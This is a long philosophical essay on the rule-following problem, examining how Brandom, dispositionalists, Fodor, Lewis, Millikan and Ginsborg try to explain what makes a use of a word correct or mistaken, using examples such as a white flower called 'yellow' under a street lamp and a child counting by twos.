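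Brandom concludes that norms are implicit in a practice, and that people put them there by treating one another's performances as correct or incorrect. In *Making it Implicit*, Hattiangadi (2003) finds three layers in his explanation. When the girl says that the tulip is yellow, she commits herself to other claims, for instance that it is coloured and isn't white. She has these commitments because other people attribute them to her. In the simplest case, attributing a commitment to someone consists in being disposed to punish or reward her.

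To show that none of this takes mysterious abilities, Brandom imagines some ancestors of ours who can't yet talk or think in concepts. They beat anyone who enters a certain hut without showing a leaf from the right kind of tree. Brandom suggests that by beating people for this, they already treat entering without a leaf as incorrect, before any of them could say that it is. The father's shake of the head in the garden plays the same role as the beating.

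Hattiangadi argues that this account fails Brandom's own tests. She imagines two members of such a community, John and Emma. John points at something and makes the sounds "that's red", and Emma becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances and not in others. Later she punishes him. He may have broken a commitment to say "that's not blue" or a commitment to say "that's not grue", where a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time, or if it is blue and nobody does. The punishment does not settle which commitment he broke.

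If Emma's attitude is only a disposition to hit John, the question has no answer, because her blows fit both commitments. Brandom himself says that no set of responses singles out one regularity as the one it reinforces. The question does have an answer if Emma thinks that John has committed himself to the thing's not being blue. But then she has the concept of blue, which she can apply correctly or incorrectly, so the standard that her punishments were meant to explain already exists.

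The same is true of the father if we consider only the shake of his head. He could be objecting to calling white things yellow, to calling tulips yellow, or to pointing. In real life we would ask him, but nobody could ask the people with the sticks.

His correction might also be mistaken. Suppose the flower was a daisy and the girl was pointing at its yellow middle. She was right, even though he shook his head. So a remark isn't incorrect just because somebody treats it as incorrect. Treating it as incorrect must itself be correct. Brandom accepts this, and says that it is norms all the way down. He adds that some punishments take away a person's standing rather than cause pain, as when people who break one rule lose the right to attend the weekly festival. But if the right to attend has to exist before anybody can lose it, this kind of punishment can't be where norms come from.

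### Replies for Brandom

Brandom can't say that the creatures with the sticks simply see that going in without a leaf is incorrect, as they see that it is raining. As Hattiangadi points out, the incorrectness would then have to be there before anyone reacted to it, but Brandom thinks that norms are "in some sense creatures of ours".

In a note on the philosopher Gideon Rosen's criticism of Brandom, Hattiangadi explains why a comparison with money doesn't help Brandom. Pieces of metal become coins because people treat them as coins, and nobody finds that circular. But people who treat a piece of metal as a coin have beliefs and intentions about what they can do with it, so their thoughts already have content. Brandom is trying to explain how anything comes to have content.

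A defender could also appeal to the many inferences that connect each word to others. As well as shaking his head at "yellow", the father objects when his daughter says that a buttercup is colourless, or that one petal is yellow and white all over. Together these corrections leave fewer possibilities open, but a sceptic who has changed the meaning of "yellow" can change "white" and "colourless" to match. Hattiangadi observes that Brandom doesn't present the inferences as crucial to solving this problem.

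Brandom's best reply appeals to the person interpreting the community. He says that an interpreter who takes a community to have a practice must take its members to be attributing commitments to one another. When we say that Emma punished John for calling a blue thing red, we are interpreting them as an anthropologist might interpret people she has just met, and our own standards exclude grue. Hattiangadi answers that this reverses the order of explanation. Brandom meant the example of the creatures with the sticks to show how there could be norms before there was language, and he repeated in a 1997 reply to his critics that such practices come first. The example can't show this if the creatures have norms only once someone with a language interprets them.

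Her answer is a good objection to Brandom as long as he is trying to derive norms from something that has none. But one can read the last chapter of his book as giving up that aim. On this reading, we can describe Emma either as an observer would, by recording her movements and predicting the next blow, or as holding John to what he said, and neither description replaces the other. It makes sense to ask what she punished him for only under the second description, where the question usually has an ordinary answer. The circle is harmless on this reading because Brandom isn't claiming to derive norms from blows.

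Brandom's position would then be fairly close to McDowell's, with a far more detailed account of how commitments fit together, but it would no longer explain where the standard comes from. Hattiangadi allows that a philosopher may decline to explain this, as McDowell does, if he first argues that the demand for an explanation is a mistake. But Brandom had accepted the demand and promised to meet it. Janović and Babič set his theory aside for a related reason. It treats the rules of language as normative from the start, and they want to know how those rules became normative.

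Hattiangadi draws a different lesson from Brandom's failure. She thinks he dismissed dispositions too quickly. She finds it plausible that rules are implicit in practice, and that an explanation of them may assume only abilities to respond differently to different things. Those abilities are dispositions. If the father's dispositions could determine that he was objecting to calling white things yellow, and not to pointing or to tulips, his shake of the head would have been a definite correction before anyone interpreted it. The rest of Brandom's account could then build on such corrections.

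## Can dispositions or biological functions supply the standard?

Hattiangadi's suggestion about dispositions is a common starting point for naturalists, who hope to explain meaning in terms the natural sciences could use. On the simplest version, a speaker means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to answer with the sum, and yellow by "yellow" if she is disposed to apply the word to yellow things.

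A person's dispositions cover questions she has never answered. A glass that nobody has dropped can be fragile, and a woman who has never added 68 and 57 may have been disposed all along to say 125. If she was, and if dispositions fix meaning, she didn't mean quus as Kripke first defined it. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, points out that theories on which a word means whatever regularly causes people to use it are versions of the dispositional view, and he thinks the view's influence would be hard to exaggerate.

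### Kripke's three objections

Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it agrees with plus for every pair of numbers she could add and gives 5 for the rest, in which case her dispositions fit both functions.

Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions are infinite in the same way. A fragile glass would break in any number of places, including a planet of Alpha Centauri that it will never reach. In 1989 Boghossian also thought that Kripke hadn't made his case, since physicists use the ideal gas laws without knowing everything that would be true of an ideal gas. But he noted that some idealisations are illegitimate. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but that doesn't give any actual tortoise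 the ability to do so.

He later came to agree with Kripke on this point, in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a glass on Alpha Centauri is still an ordinary glass, but a woman who could add numbers of any size might need a brain as big as the universe. Such a brain would also let her beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet nobody concludes from this that she has the capacity to be world champion. The objection is weaker for colour words, because she could call a daffodil on Alpha Centauri "yellow" without any change to her mind, provided she lived long enough and travelled fast enough to get there.

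Kripke's next objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers "28" to "19 + 19". If she means whatever function she is disposed to compute, she means one that gives 28 for those numbers, and her answer is right. Including her dispositions to correct herself doesn't solve this, because people sometimes miscorrect a long column of figures or accept a wrong correction from someone else.

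Kripke's last objection is that what a speaker would say isn't the same as what she should say. He imagines a sign, "*", that he has given no meaning. Shown two numbers with "*" between them, he picks an answer at random. If determinism is true, there is a fact about which number he would give for each pair, so his dispositions with "*" are just as definite as his dispositions with "+". But none of his answers with "*" is right or wrong. Kripke thinks pointing to a machine built to add wouldn't help either.

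Philosophers disagree about how much this adds to the objection about mistakes. Blackburn thinks dispositions can select which function a speaker means, but can't explain what it is to be faithful to a rule. Boghossian asks what would be left to explain if a theory sorted every use of a word into correct and incorrect. In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, he says the "normativity" of meaning is just a new label for the familiar fact that words have conditions of correct use.

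### Three white flowers under a street lamp

Suppose that in one summer a woman says "yellow" of 100 yellow flowers and of 3 white ones that she sees under a yellowish street lamp. The same 103 uses include 3 mistakes if she means yellow by the word, but none if she means "yellow, or white under that lamp".

On the simple view, she means whatever she is disposed to apply the word to. Since she would also say "yellow" of the next white flower under the lamp, her word has the second meaning, and her mistakes no longer count as mistakes. The same would be true of any mistake that she was regularly disposed to make. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the view replaces an ordinary meaning with one that contains an "or". In Boghossian's example, someone who takes a horsey-looking cow for a horse on a dark night would mean "horse or cow" by "horse".

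The 3 uses matter even though they are few. If we score each meaning by the proportion of uses it makes correct, yellow scores about 97 per cent and its rival scores 100. With 10,000 yellow flowers the gap would shrink, but yellow would still come second. Asking more people doesn't help either. Boghossian remarks that if he can mistake a cow for a horse on a dark night, so could 17,000 people just like him, and the lamp could mislead just as many.

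The woman's later correction looks more promising. She carries a flower to the window and says that it is white after all. If she had meant "yellow, or white under that lamp", she would have had no reason to correct her earlier remark. But a naturalist has to justify preferring her judgement at the window to her judgement in the street. The obvious reason is that daylight is better for judging colours.

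### Conditions in which nobody goes wrong

According to Boghossian, a successful repair requires the naturalist to find a property, M, that belongs to every disposition to use the word correctly and to no others. The naturalist must describe M without words such as "means" and "believes", since using them would assume what needs explaining. He must also show that having M amounts to being correct, and doesn't merely accompany correctness.

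Most candidates for M pick out dispositions by the conditions in which people exercise them. The American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed the conditions in which the speaker learned the word. But a child still learning the word would also have said "yellow" if shown a white flower under the lamp, so her dispositions at that time had the same problem.

In a 2020 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Jared Warren appeals to normal situations, in which the speaker is clearheaded. She isn't drunk or exhausted, and the air contains no mind-bending chemicals. She means addition if, in the overwhelming majority of such situations, she is stably disposed to give the sum, so that her wrong answers make up a shrinking share of the total. The encyclopedia objects that a clearheaded speaker who gives sums might mean some quus-like function and be answering incorrectly. It argues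 that Warren can exclude every such function only by mentioning what the speaker means.

This objection is incomplete. Warren claims that meaning addition consists in being disposed to give sums in normal situations, so if he is right there is no such speaker. The sceptic needs a reason to think that clearheadedness isn't enough. The street lamp provides one for colour words, because the woman who walks under it may be sober, well rested and breathing clean air.

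If the naturalist also requires good light, he has to know what a word means to choose the right light for it. Daylight is best for "yellow", darkness for "luminous" and an ultraviolet lamp for "fluorescent". The street lamp doesn't interfere with using a word that means "yellow, or white under the street lamp".

Her other beliefs can also lead her to use the word incorrectly. Even in perfect light, she may call a yellow tulip "white" because she wrongly believes that the shop has yellow bulbs. To exclude this case, the naturalist has to say that she has no misleading beliefs about the flower. But beliefs have content, and he was trying to explain content as well as meaning.

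He does better to let the speaker's own habits determine the conditions, by counting only the verdicts she would keep however long she went on looking. This might pick out daylight for "yellow" and ultraviolet for "fluorescent" without anyone having to name them. But it works only if further looking brings her closer to the truth, which it won't if she is stubborn about the bulbs.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

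The American philosopher Jerry Fodor tried to explain error without finding conditions that exclude it. In *A Theory of Content* (1990), he explains it by how one causal connection depends on another. Roughly, a word means yellow if two things are true:

1. It is a law that yellow things cause people to say the word.
2. If anything else causes people to say it, this is only because yellow things do. Without the connection between yellow things and the word, the other connection would fail too. But the connection with yellow things would survive without the other one.

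Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. White flowers under the lamp make the woman say "yellow" because they look to her like yellow flowers. If she moved to France and began to say "jaune" when she saw a yellow flower, white flowers under the lamp would stop making her say "yellow" too. If she learned to recognise the lamp instead, she would stop calling the white flowers under it "yellow" but would still use the word for yellow ones. So her three uses of "yellow" for white flowers count as mistakes under a test that doesn't use the notion of meaning.

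A critic can ask why "yellow" doesn't mean yellowish light at the eye. Both kinds of flower make her say the word by sending such light into her eyes, and if the word meant that, she was right 103 times. Fodor's answer is roughly that no single kind of stimulation causes every use of a word. She may also call a flower "yellow" because she has read the seed packet or a neighbour told her, and those uses concern the flower's colour, not the light reaching her eyes.

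It is harder to see why the dependent connection should be *wrong*. A dog may drool at a bell only because it drools at meat. If it stopped drooling at meat, it would stop drooling at the bell too, but it could stop drooling at the bell and still drool at meat. Yet the dog hasn't mistaken the bell for meat. Fodor could reply that drool isn't a symbol, but then he needs to explain what makes something a symbol without using the notion of meaning. His condition may well identify which of the woman's dispositions depends on the other without explaining why that dependence makes her remark incorrect.

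### Lewis and natural meanings

The American philosopher David Lewis thought the naive answer to Kripke's sceptic was right. A speaker who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas one who quadds does something different. Nothing in our speaker amounts to an intention to do something different, so she means addition. The sceptic will ask what makes adding "the same". In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis answers that some properties are objectively more natural than others, which means, roughly, that things that share them really are alike. Having unit charge is perfectly natural. Adding is not, but it is more natural than quadding, which Lewis calls "worse by a disjunction".

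On a common reading of Lewis, a speaker's words have the meanings that the best interpretation assigns them, and the best interpretation balances fit with her use of the words against the naturalness of the meanings. "Yellow, or white under that lamp" fits 3 more of the woman's remarks than "yellow" does, but "yellow" is a more natural meaning. If its naturalness outweighs those 3 remarks, she means yellow and has made 3 mistakes. Lewis doesn't need conditions in which she can't go wrong. If she went on to call 3,000 white flowers under street lamps "yellow", fit might outweigh naturalness, and it isn't obvious exactly when it should.

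Kripke's argument against choosing the simpler hypothesis doesn't refute Lewis. Kripke treated simplicity as evidence about what the speaker meant, whereas for Lewis naturalness is part of what makes it true that she meant plus.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Boghossian's objection that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both properties such as charge and functions such as plus. It adds that a speaker knows what she means without first working out which candidate meaning is most natural. Lewis could answer that people also know when they are thirsty without knowing what thirst consists in. But he would still have to explain why a speaker should have special authority about what she means if her meaning depends partly on a fact about the world that she may never have thought about.

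### The hoverfly's turn

Purposes provide a familiar kind of standard, because things can fail to achieve them. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, the American philosopher Ruth Millikan (1990) argues that to mean to follow a rule is to have following it as a purpose. A person can't represent all her purposes to herself, because she would need a rule for how to interpret each representation, and the regress would start again. Her most basic purposes must therefore be unexpressed, even in thought, and Millikan thinks they are biological.

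In Millikan's sense, a heart's biological purpose is whatever earlier hearts did that explains why there are still hearts. They pumped blood, which kept animals alive long enough to breed. They also made a sound, but the sound doesn't explain why animals have hearts, so making it isn't part of their purpose.

Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after anything that might be a passing female, including pebbles and distant birds. He turns to intercept his target rather than flying straight at it. According to the biologists Collett and Land, whom Millikan quotes, the angle of his turn equals the angle of the target's image on his retina, minus a tenth of the image's speed in degrees per second, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is at 60 degrees and moves at 100 degrees per second, he turns 130 degrees (60 − 10 − 180 = −130). The formula works because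 females are all about the same size and fly at about 8 metres per second.

The fly presumably doesn't do this sum. His nerves turn him by the right amount, and he inherited them from males that caught females by turning this way. Turning by that amount is therefore one of his biological purposes, and he can fail to do it. A fly's purposes are different from his dispositions. A blind male has no disposition to turn, but turning is still what his inner mechanism is for. All hoverflies are disposed to squash when someone steps on them, but that isn't one of their purposes. If a gust of wind blows a male round to exactly the right angle, he conforms to the rule only by accident, like the cyclist whose chain came off at a red light.

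Millikan calls the rule about the image a proximal rule, because it concerns the fly's own retina. The fly also has a distal rule, which concerns the world beyond his body and requires him to catch any female he sees. When he darts after a pebble, he follows the proximal rule and breaks the distal one, although nothing is wrong with his nerves. The distal rule still applies however often this happens. Very few sperm reach an egg, but reaching one is what their tails are for, because only sperm that reached eggs helped to produce more sperm with tails.

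Millikan can use the same distinction to help explain why the woman was wrong under the street lamp. If the purpose of saying "yellow" is to say it of yellow things, she failed to achieve it with the 3 white flowers, just as a healthy hoverfly fails when he chases a pebble. Some naturalists instead take the ideal conditions for using a word to be those in which the speaker's eyes and brain work as they evolved to. The woman's eyes and brain work properly under the lamp, so that theory implies that her remark there was correct.

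### The quoverfly

Kripke's sceptic can try the same argument on the hoverfly. Suppose that no female's image has ever crossed a male's retina at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Every successful turn in history then also fits what Millikan calls the quoverfly rule, under which the male should turn as before but do nothing at speeds in that range.

Millikan replies that following the quoverfly rule doesn't explain why earlier males caught females. We can drop the rule's exception from the explanation without weakening it. Similarly, her coat keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red.

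Her reply also works if every normal male hoverfly has a blind spot for those speeds and does nothing when they occur. His dispositions then fit the quoverfly rule exactly, but doing nothing never helped his ancestors breed. She could answer Kripke's objection from finitude in the same way. People can't add extremely long numbers, but this may be a blind spot they all share rather than part of what their adding is for.

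This reply assumes, as Millikan admits, that the exception makes the rule more complicated in fact, and not just in our language. If a language had a short word for quoverfly turns and no word for ordinary ones, its speakers would need an extra clause to state the ordinary rule. So Millikan, like Lewis, needs an objective difference between natural properties and artificial ones. She says her project is to solve Kripke's paradox, not to defend common-sense ontology. That seems fair when she is explaining hoverflies, since biologists rely on this difference too. But anyone who doubts that plus is objectively more natural than quus will have the same doubt about her account of "plus".

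### From soap to "plus"

Nobody inherits a rule for using "yellow", so Millikan has to explain how an animal can acquire a new purpose by learning. If a rat falls ill within a few hours of eating something, it avoids that taste from then on. Rats have this tendency because it helped earlier rats to survive, so following this general rule is one of their biological purposes. If a rat eats soap and then falls ill, it at once acquires the purpose of avoiding what tastes like soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before. Avoiding the taste may not benefit the rat. Its illness may have come from an infection, and a rat that has learned to avoid corn may starve in a barn full of it.

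Millikan thinks that people learn words in a broadly similar way, although the inherited rules are probably much more abstract. When a child learns arithmetic, general human rules for forming concepts combine with her lessons to give her the purpose of adding when she meets "plus". When she sincerely asserts something, her purpose is to say something true, for example to say that it is snowing in Atlanta only if it is. Speakers can achieve this by different means. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, relied on very different evidence from most English speakers, but Millikan sees no reason to deny that she spoke English.

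Millikan still has to explain why a learned word should have truth as its purpose and not approval. She says that a circus poodle riding a bicycle is trying to get its dinner, and we can say the same of the parrot and its seeds. If a child says "yellow" to make her father smile, his smile would make the remark a success whatever the colour of the flower. Millikan's best answer is that people listen to one another because sentences often enough correspond to things that speaker and listener can both deal with. If sentences corresponded only to what was happening at the ends of the speaker's nerves, she sees no reason why anyone else would take an interest in them. She compares speaking falsely to disturbing the other sticks in jackstraws, which a player either has or hasn't done, regardless of what the other players agree to say.

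Millikan's account is weakest where Kripke's sceptic is most demanding. She states the general rule for the rat, so anyone can check that the rule about soap follows from it. She doesn't state the human rule from which adding is supposed to follow, and says that finding it is a job for psychologists. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest, on her behalf, that following the quus rule isn't one of our biological purposes because it isn't what helped our predecessors to survive. But adding numbers above 57 can have helped very few of them to survive. The answer to the sceptic therefore has to come from a general rule that nobody has stated, together with a finite course of lessons that fits quus as well as plus.

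Millikan answers people who ask how she knows that we don't all mean quus by "plus". She replies that if we did, "plus" would mean quus, and we would say so with the sentence "we all mean plus". This should reassure a speaker who fears she has misunderstood herself, but it doesn't explain what makes "plus" mean plus.

### Which purpose?

Even if some properties are more natural than others, one history of selection may fit several purposes. Fodor raised this problem with frogs, which snap at flies and also at small pellets. Frogs that snapped at flies did well, but so did frogs that snapped at small dark moving things where most such things were flies. If a frog's purpose is only to catch small dark moving things, it hasn't made a mistake when it swallows a pellet.

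Millikan can reply that pellets never fed any frog. Similarly, only the males that caught females became ancestors, so chasing every moving speck isn't a male hoverfly's purpose. But every female that helped a male become an ancestor was also fertile, so perhaps his purpose is to catch fertile females. Millikan suggests in a note looking for the most immediate explanation of what the turning mechanism does. The mechanism has done its job once the male reaches a female, and her fertility matters only after that.

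Words may need finer distinctions than this test can draw. Suppose a family of lemon growers teaches its children to say "yellow" at lemons, which has been useful because yellow lemons are usually ripe. A child then says "yellow" of a lemon that is yellow but unripe. Her remark is true if the word means yellow and false if it means ripe, and the word's usefulness to the family doesn't settle which it means. Her parents have probably also called buttercups "yellow", which rules out ripeness, but this answer relies on her lessons, which are finite, and on the general rule by which she learned from them.

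### A copy without a past

Millikan holds that a thing's function always comes from its history. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turning its molecules into an exact copy of him. Suppose the lightning instead made a copy of the woman with the flower. The copy walks out of the swamp, picks a white flower under the street lamp and says "yellow". Then she carries it to a window and says, "Oh, it's white. I was wrong."

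The copy has all the original woman's dispositions, but she has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On Millikan's account, her eyes therefore aren't for seeing and her words have no purpose. It also follows that she wasn't wrong about the flower, and that her present belief that she was wrong isn't a mistake either. Many people find this incredible, although Davidson held that the copy in his own example would mean nothing by its words, because it hadn't learned them from the things they stand for.

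A defender of Millikan can compare the copy to spilled ink that happens to form a perfect twenty-pound note, which wouldn't be worth twenty pounds even if every shop in town accepted it. The defender can also say that Millikan is explaining meaning in creatures that actually exist, and that our reactions to a creature nobody will ever meet are poor evidence about them.

These replies work fairly well for the copy's first few minutes, but the case becomes harder for Millikan over a longer period. Suppose the copy works in a flower shop for fifty years, correcting customers and accepting correction from them. The rat got its new purpose from an inherited way of learning, but the copy has inherited nothing. So on a strict reading of Millikan, she never makes a mistake about a flower in all that time. Millikan could avoid this conclusion by allowing some of the copy's habits to acquire purposes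 through their effects in the shop, but then those purposes would no longer depend on evolution.

Millikan mentions the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's suggestion that meaning seems paradoxical because we think of it as something that can be complete at a given moment, but says she won't try to solve that paradox. Somebody who thinks that the copy means yellow as soon as she leaves the swamp is probably thinking of meaning in this way.

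### Is a failed purpose a mistake?

Malfunction can't be the same as incorrectness. A heart that stops has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, and neither has a sperm that dies before reaching the egg. The woman under the street lamp did make a mistake, although nothing in her had malfunctioned.

Millikan needn't equate failure with falsehood. On her account, a failure is a falsehood when the thing that failed was supposed to do its job by corresponding to something else. If a honeybee finds nectar 10 degrees off the line from the hive to the sun, she is supposed to dance at 10 degrees off the vertical, and other bees then fly towards the nectar. If she dances at 20 degrees, they go the wrong way. It is natural to say that her dance was wrong about where the nectar was, whereas a stopped heart isn't wrong about anything.

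Sellars's clock and the child in the garden seemed to get their standards from other people. Millikan adds the bee, whose dance has a purpose that nobody gave it. If Millikan is right, the series of teachers can begin with creatures whose signals could already be wrong, even though nobody had taught them a rule.

It is less clear that this gives a speaker a reason to care about the standard. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, argues that responding as one would in ideal conditions isn't the same as responding as one ought. Salt fails to dissolve in water that is already saturated with salt, but nobody says it isn't doing as it ought. Her example doesn't count against Millikan, because salt has no biological purposes. A hoverfly does, but when he darts after a pebble he can't regard that as a mistake, whereas the woman does regard her remark about the flower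 as one.

Boghossian allowed in 1989 that a non-circular account of proper functioning might capture the normative force of meaning. But he also required that speakers be inherently motivated to satisfy a correctness condition. Suppose a biologist convinced the woman that colour words had spread because they impressed potential mates. She would still say that the flower was white and that she had been wrong to call it yellow. Millikan could reply that a purpose can guide the woman's judgement without her knowing where it came from. This seems right, but it does not explain what it is for her to take her own answer to be wrong. Ginsborg tries to build this attitude into the speaker's dispositions. Miller (2019) argues in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* that Ginsborg has no adequate reply to Kripke's objection from finitude.

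## Can a response be appropriate before the speaker has a rule?

In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, Ginsborg describes a girl who can recite the numbers well into the hundreds and has just learned to count by twos. The girl says "2, 4, 6, 8" and so on up to "40", then "42". An adult stops her and asks whether she shouldn't have said "43". Ginsborg uses the example to argue that a speaker can take her response to be the right one before she has any rule for it.

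The girl's reply will depend on how she learned. If her teachers had her add 2 to 2, then to 4, then to 6, she can justify her answer by a rule, saying that 40 and 2 make 42. But she may have learned to count by twos the way most children learn to count by ones, by listening to other people and joining in while they encouraged and corrected her. She may then not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?", and may have no idea what saying "42" after "40" has in common with saying "40" after "38". Ginsborg finds it plausible that she would still be puzzled if someone suggested "43", and would insist that "42" comes next, or belongs there, as firmly as a child who could cite the rule.

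Ginsborg calls the "ought" in this claim primitive normativity. A response is appropriate in this primitive sense if it fits what came before and the fit doesn't depend on a rule the speaker already grasps. The idea also covers cases without numbers, such as sorting by colour. A child who hasn't yet mastered the word "green" may drop a green spoon into a box of green things, sensing that it belongs there and that a blue spoon doesn't. Ginsborg later found an even simpler case in Wittgenstein's notes, a game in which one person claps whenever another does. A one-year-old can learn to play it long before anyone would credit her with the concept of clapping, let alone a rule about when to clap.

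### What the parrot lacks

Suppose someone trains a parrot to say "green" by showing it green things, all of which happen to be opaque and inedible. The parrot will probably go on to say "green" when it sees a green apple or a translucent green cup. Nothing in the training ruled out saying "green" only for things that are green, opaque and inedible, so the parrot's nature must partly explain how it goes on. Ginsborg explains the girl's "42" in the same way. The girl recites numbers at all, and starts with 2, because of her training. But she goes from 40 to 42, rather than 43, because human beings naturally respond that way to such training.

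So the girl says "42" because of her natural tendencies, not because she sees that it is appropriate. Those tendencies are also why she takes "42" to be appropriate. The parrot has similar tendencies, but when it says "green", it doesn't take that to be the appropriate response to the apple.

Ginsborg admits she can't conclusively rule out two other descriptions of the girl. In the first, the girl has no such attitude, only feelings such as pleasure at the prospect of an adult's approval. In the second, she already grasps the rule "add two" but can't put it into words. Ginsborg thinks children come to grasp such rules by counting and sorting, so the girl can't need to grasp the rule first. But if the girl acquired only a habit like the parrot's, it isn't clear why the habit should bring her closer to grasping a rule. Coming to see certain numbers, or certain spoons, as belonging together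 would bring her closer.

This is a reason to hope for something in between, but not yet evidence that children have it. The girl's protest is some evidence, since a child who wanted only approval would have little reason to insist on "42" against an adult. But a parrot may also make a fuss when its seed doesn't come. Adults are a clearer case. Ginsborg takes her idea from Immanuel Kant's account of beauty, in which a person who finds something beautiful thinks everyone ought to respond as she does, though she has no rule to derive this from. People seem to make such claims about songs and landscapes, so Ginsborg hasn't invented the attitude just to answer Kripke.

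### Past use and past meaning

Kripke assumes that a speaker can't justify answering "125" without first showing that she meant plus, because "125" is right only if it fits what she meant. Ginsborg denies this, arguing that the speaker can say "125" is appropriate given the sums she has done before, whatever she meant by "plus" when she did them, just as "42" is appropriate after "40".

Kripke discusses an intelligence tester who asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. He says that no number is uniquely appropriate, because indefinitely many rules fit the first four. Ginsborg replies that this assumes a number can be appropriate only by fitting a rule, and Kripke never argues for that. She acknowledges that mathematicians have catalogued hundreds of sequences containing these four numbers, and she imagines a child who continues one of them with 30, 32, 126, 128. The numbers in this sequence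 are the neighbours of the Mersenne primes, which are primes one less than a power of two, such as 31 and 127. The child may be a genius, but unlike a child who says "10", she owes the tester an explanation of why 30 comes next.

To answer the sceptic's question about what the speaker meant, Ginsborg adds a condition to the dispositional view. On her account, a speaker means addition by "plus" if two things are true:

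1. She is disposed to answer "plus" questions with the sum.
2. In giving each of these answers, she takes it to be appropriate, in the primitive sense, to her earlier uses of "plus".

Suppose she forgets to carry and answers "115" to "68 + 57". On the simple dispositional view, she has only failed to do what she was disposed to do, like a fragile glass that survives a fall because somebody wrapped it in newspaper. On Ginsborg's view, she has also failed to give the answer she was disposed to regard as appropriate, and this is enough to make "115" a mistake, even though it seemed fine to her when she said it. Her standing disposition was to say "125" and to regard that as appropriate, and carelessness interfered with it.

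This works for an occasional slip, but not for the woman under the street lamp, who regularly takes "yellow" to be appropriate for the white flowers she sees there. The second condition can't make her responses count as mistakes, because a speaker's sense of what is appropriate follows her dispositions, including her bad ones. Ginsborg assumes that a dispositional theory can deal with such cases, for example by considering only how people respond in ideal conditions. Her own condition therefore depends on some such repair, with all its difficulties.

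### Appropriate but not yet correct

When the girl finds "42" appropriate, she has to deny that "43" is. But she needn't think that another child who says "43" has made a mistake, since that child might just be saying numbers at random. To think it was a mistake, she would have to suppose that the other child was also adding two, or was also disposed to find "42" appropriate. Ginsborg therefore contrasts "appropriate" only with "not appropriate", whereas she contrasts "correct" with "incorrect".

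She needs this distinction to avoid arguing in a circle. She explains a word's meaning partly by what its speakers take to be appropriate, and she holds that nobody can use a word incorrectly unless it has a meaning. If "appropriate" were the opposite of "incorrect", her explanation of meaning would assume that the word has one.

An answer can even be correct without being appropriate. Suppose that a speaker means quaddition by "plus" without realising it. She is disposed to answer "5" to "68 + 57" and takes that answer to be appropriate. Given what she means, "5" is correct. But all her earlier sums involved numbers below 57, and Ginsborg says that the appropriate way to go on from them is still "125", so taking an answer to be appropriate doesn't make it appropriate.

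The definition doesn't cover every case of meaning something. Somebody could stipulate that "*" stands for quaddition and then answer "5" without any sense that "5" fits her earlier answers. Ginsborg therefore restricts her account to words that people can learn the way children learn their first language.

McDowell treated facts about what people mean as bedrock, which nothing more basic can explain. Ginsborg thinks we can explain them by a more basic fact, that people take their responses to be appropriate. She doesn't try to explain this attitude in terms of behaviour and feelings, so her account stops above the norm-free basic level that McDowell warned against. For this reason she calls her view only partly reductive.

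### The child who is sure of "43"

Another child might have the same lessons, go from "40" to "43", and be just as certain that "43" belongs there. Neither child can cite a rule, so it seems arbitrary to side with the child who says "42".

Ginsborg denies that the two children are on a par. If a child who has counted by twos up to 40 asks what comes next, we tell her "42" without first finding out which rule she has in mind. Ginsborg thinks our conviction about "42" outweighs our reflection on the other child, even if that reflection suggests that both claims are equally good. She compares this to Bernard Williams's point in ethics that people who believe every human being deserves equal consideration needn't give up this principle just because they can't refute every rival outlook from neutral premises.

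The comparison may show that we are entitled to keep believing that "42" is appropriate, but it doesn't show what makes the belief true. If "appropriate" meant only that most human beings find the step natural, the girl would be like the man who brought the flower that the bystanders approved of. Ginsborg insists that she is claiming more than a fact about human tendencies, but when asked what more, she can only appeal again to the conviction that "42" fits. She is as much a quietist about appropriateness as McDowell is about meaning.

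The child who says "43" is less of a threat to the definition of meaning, because the definition mentions only what a speaker *takes* to be appropriate. If this child reliably goes on in her own way and finds each step fitting, the definition implies that she is following a rule other than "add two", whether or not her sense of fit is as good as anyone else's.

### Which past uses?

In *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, Miller (2024) doubts that a speaker can tell from her past uses how to go on. Ginsborg counts as past uses everything the speaker has said and every use she has observed, including those of her parents and teachers. Hardly anyone remembers more than a fragment of this. Miller invites readers to describe their uses of "+" over the last 24 hours without mentioning what they meant by it. He argues that a speaker who doesn't know what her past uses were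 can't know which answer accords with them.

The argument is less damaging if taking an answer to fit doesn't require a belief about each earlier use. People recognise a friend's voice on the telephone without recalling the conversations from which they know it. A speaker may similarly find "125" the natural answer without recalling her earlier uses. But then it is less clear that she takes the answer to fit her *past uses*, as Ginsborg's definition requires, and not just the question.

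Miller also points out that two ordinary speakers, Smith and Jones, will have done different sums, and asks how both can be obliged to answer "125" if the answer depends on their histories. This seems the easiest of his objections to meet. One child may have started counting at 2 and another at 20, but "42" is the appropriate thing for both to say after "40".

Miller's remaining objection is that the history itself may contain mistakes. Ginsborg's girl has recited a perfect series, but a real child's might run 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16 and so on to 40. Miller doubts that "42" fits this series in the way it fits the perfect one. He thinks that if we ignore the 15 because it was a mistake, we are already relying on the rule "add two".

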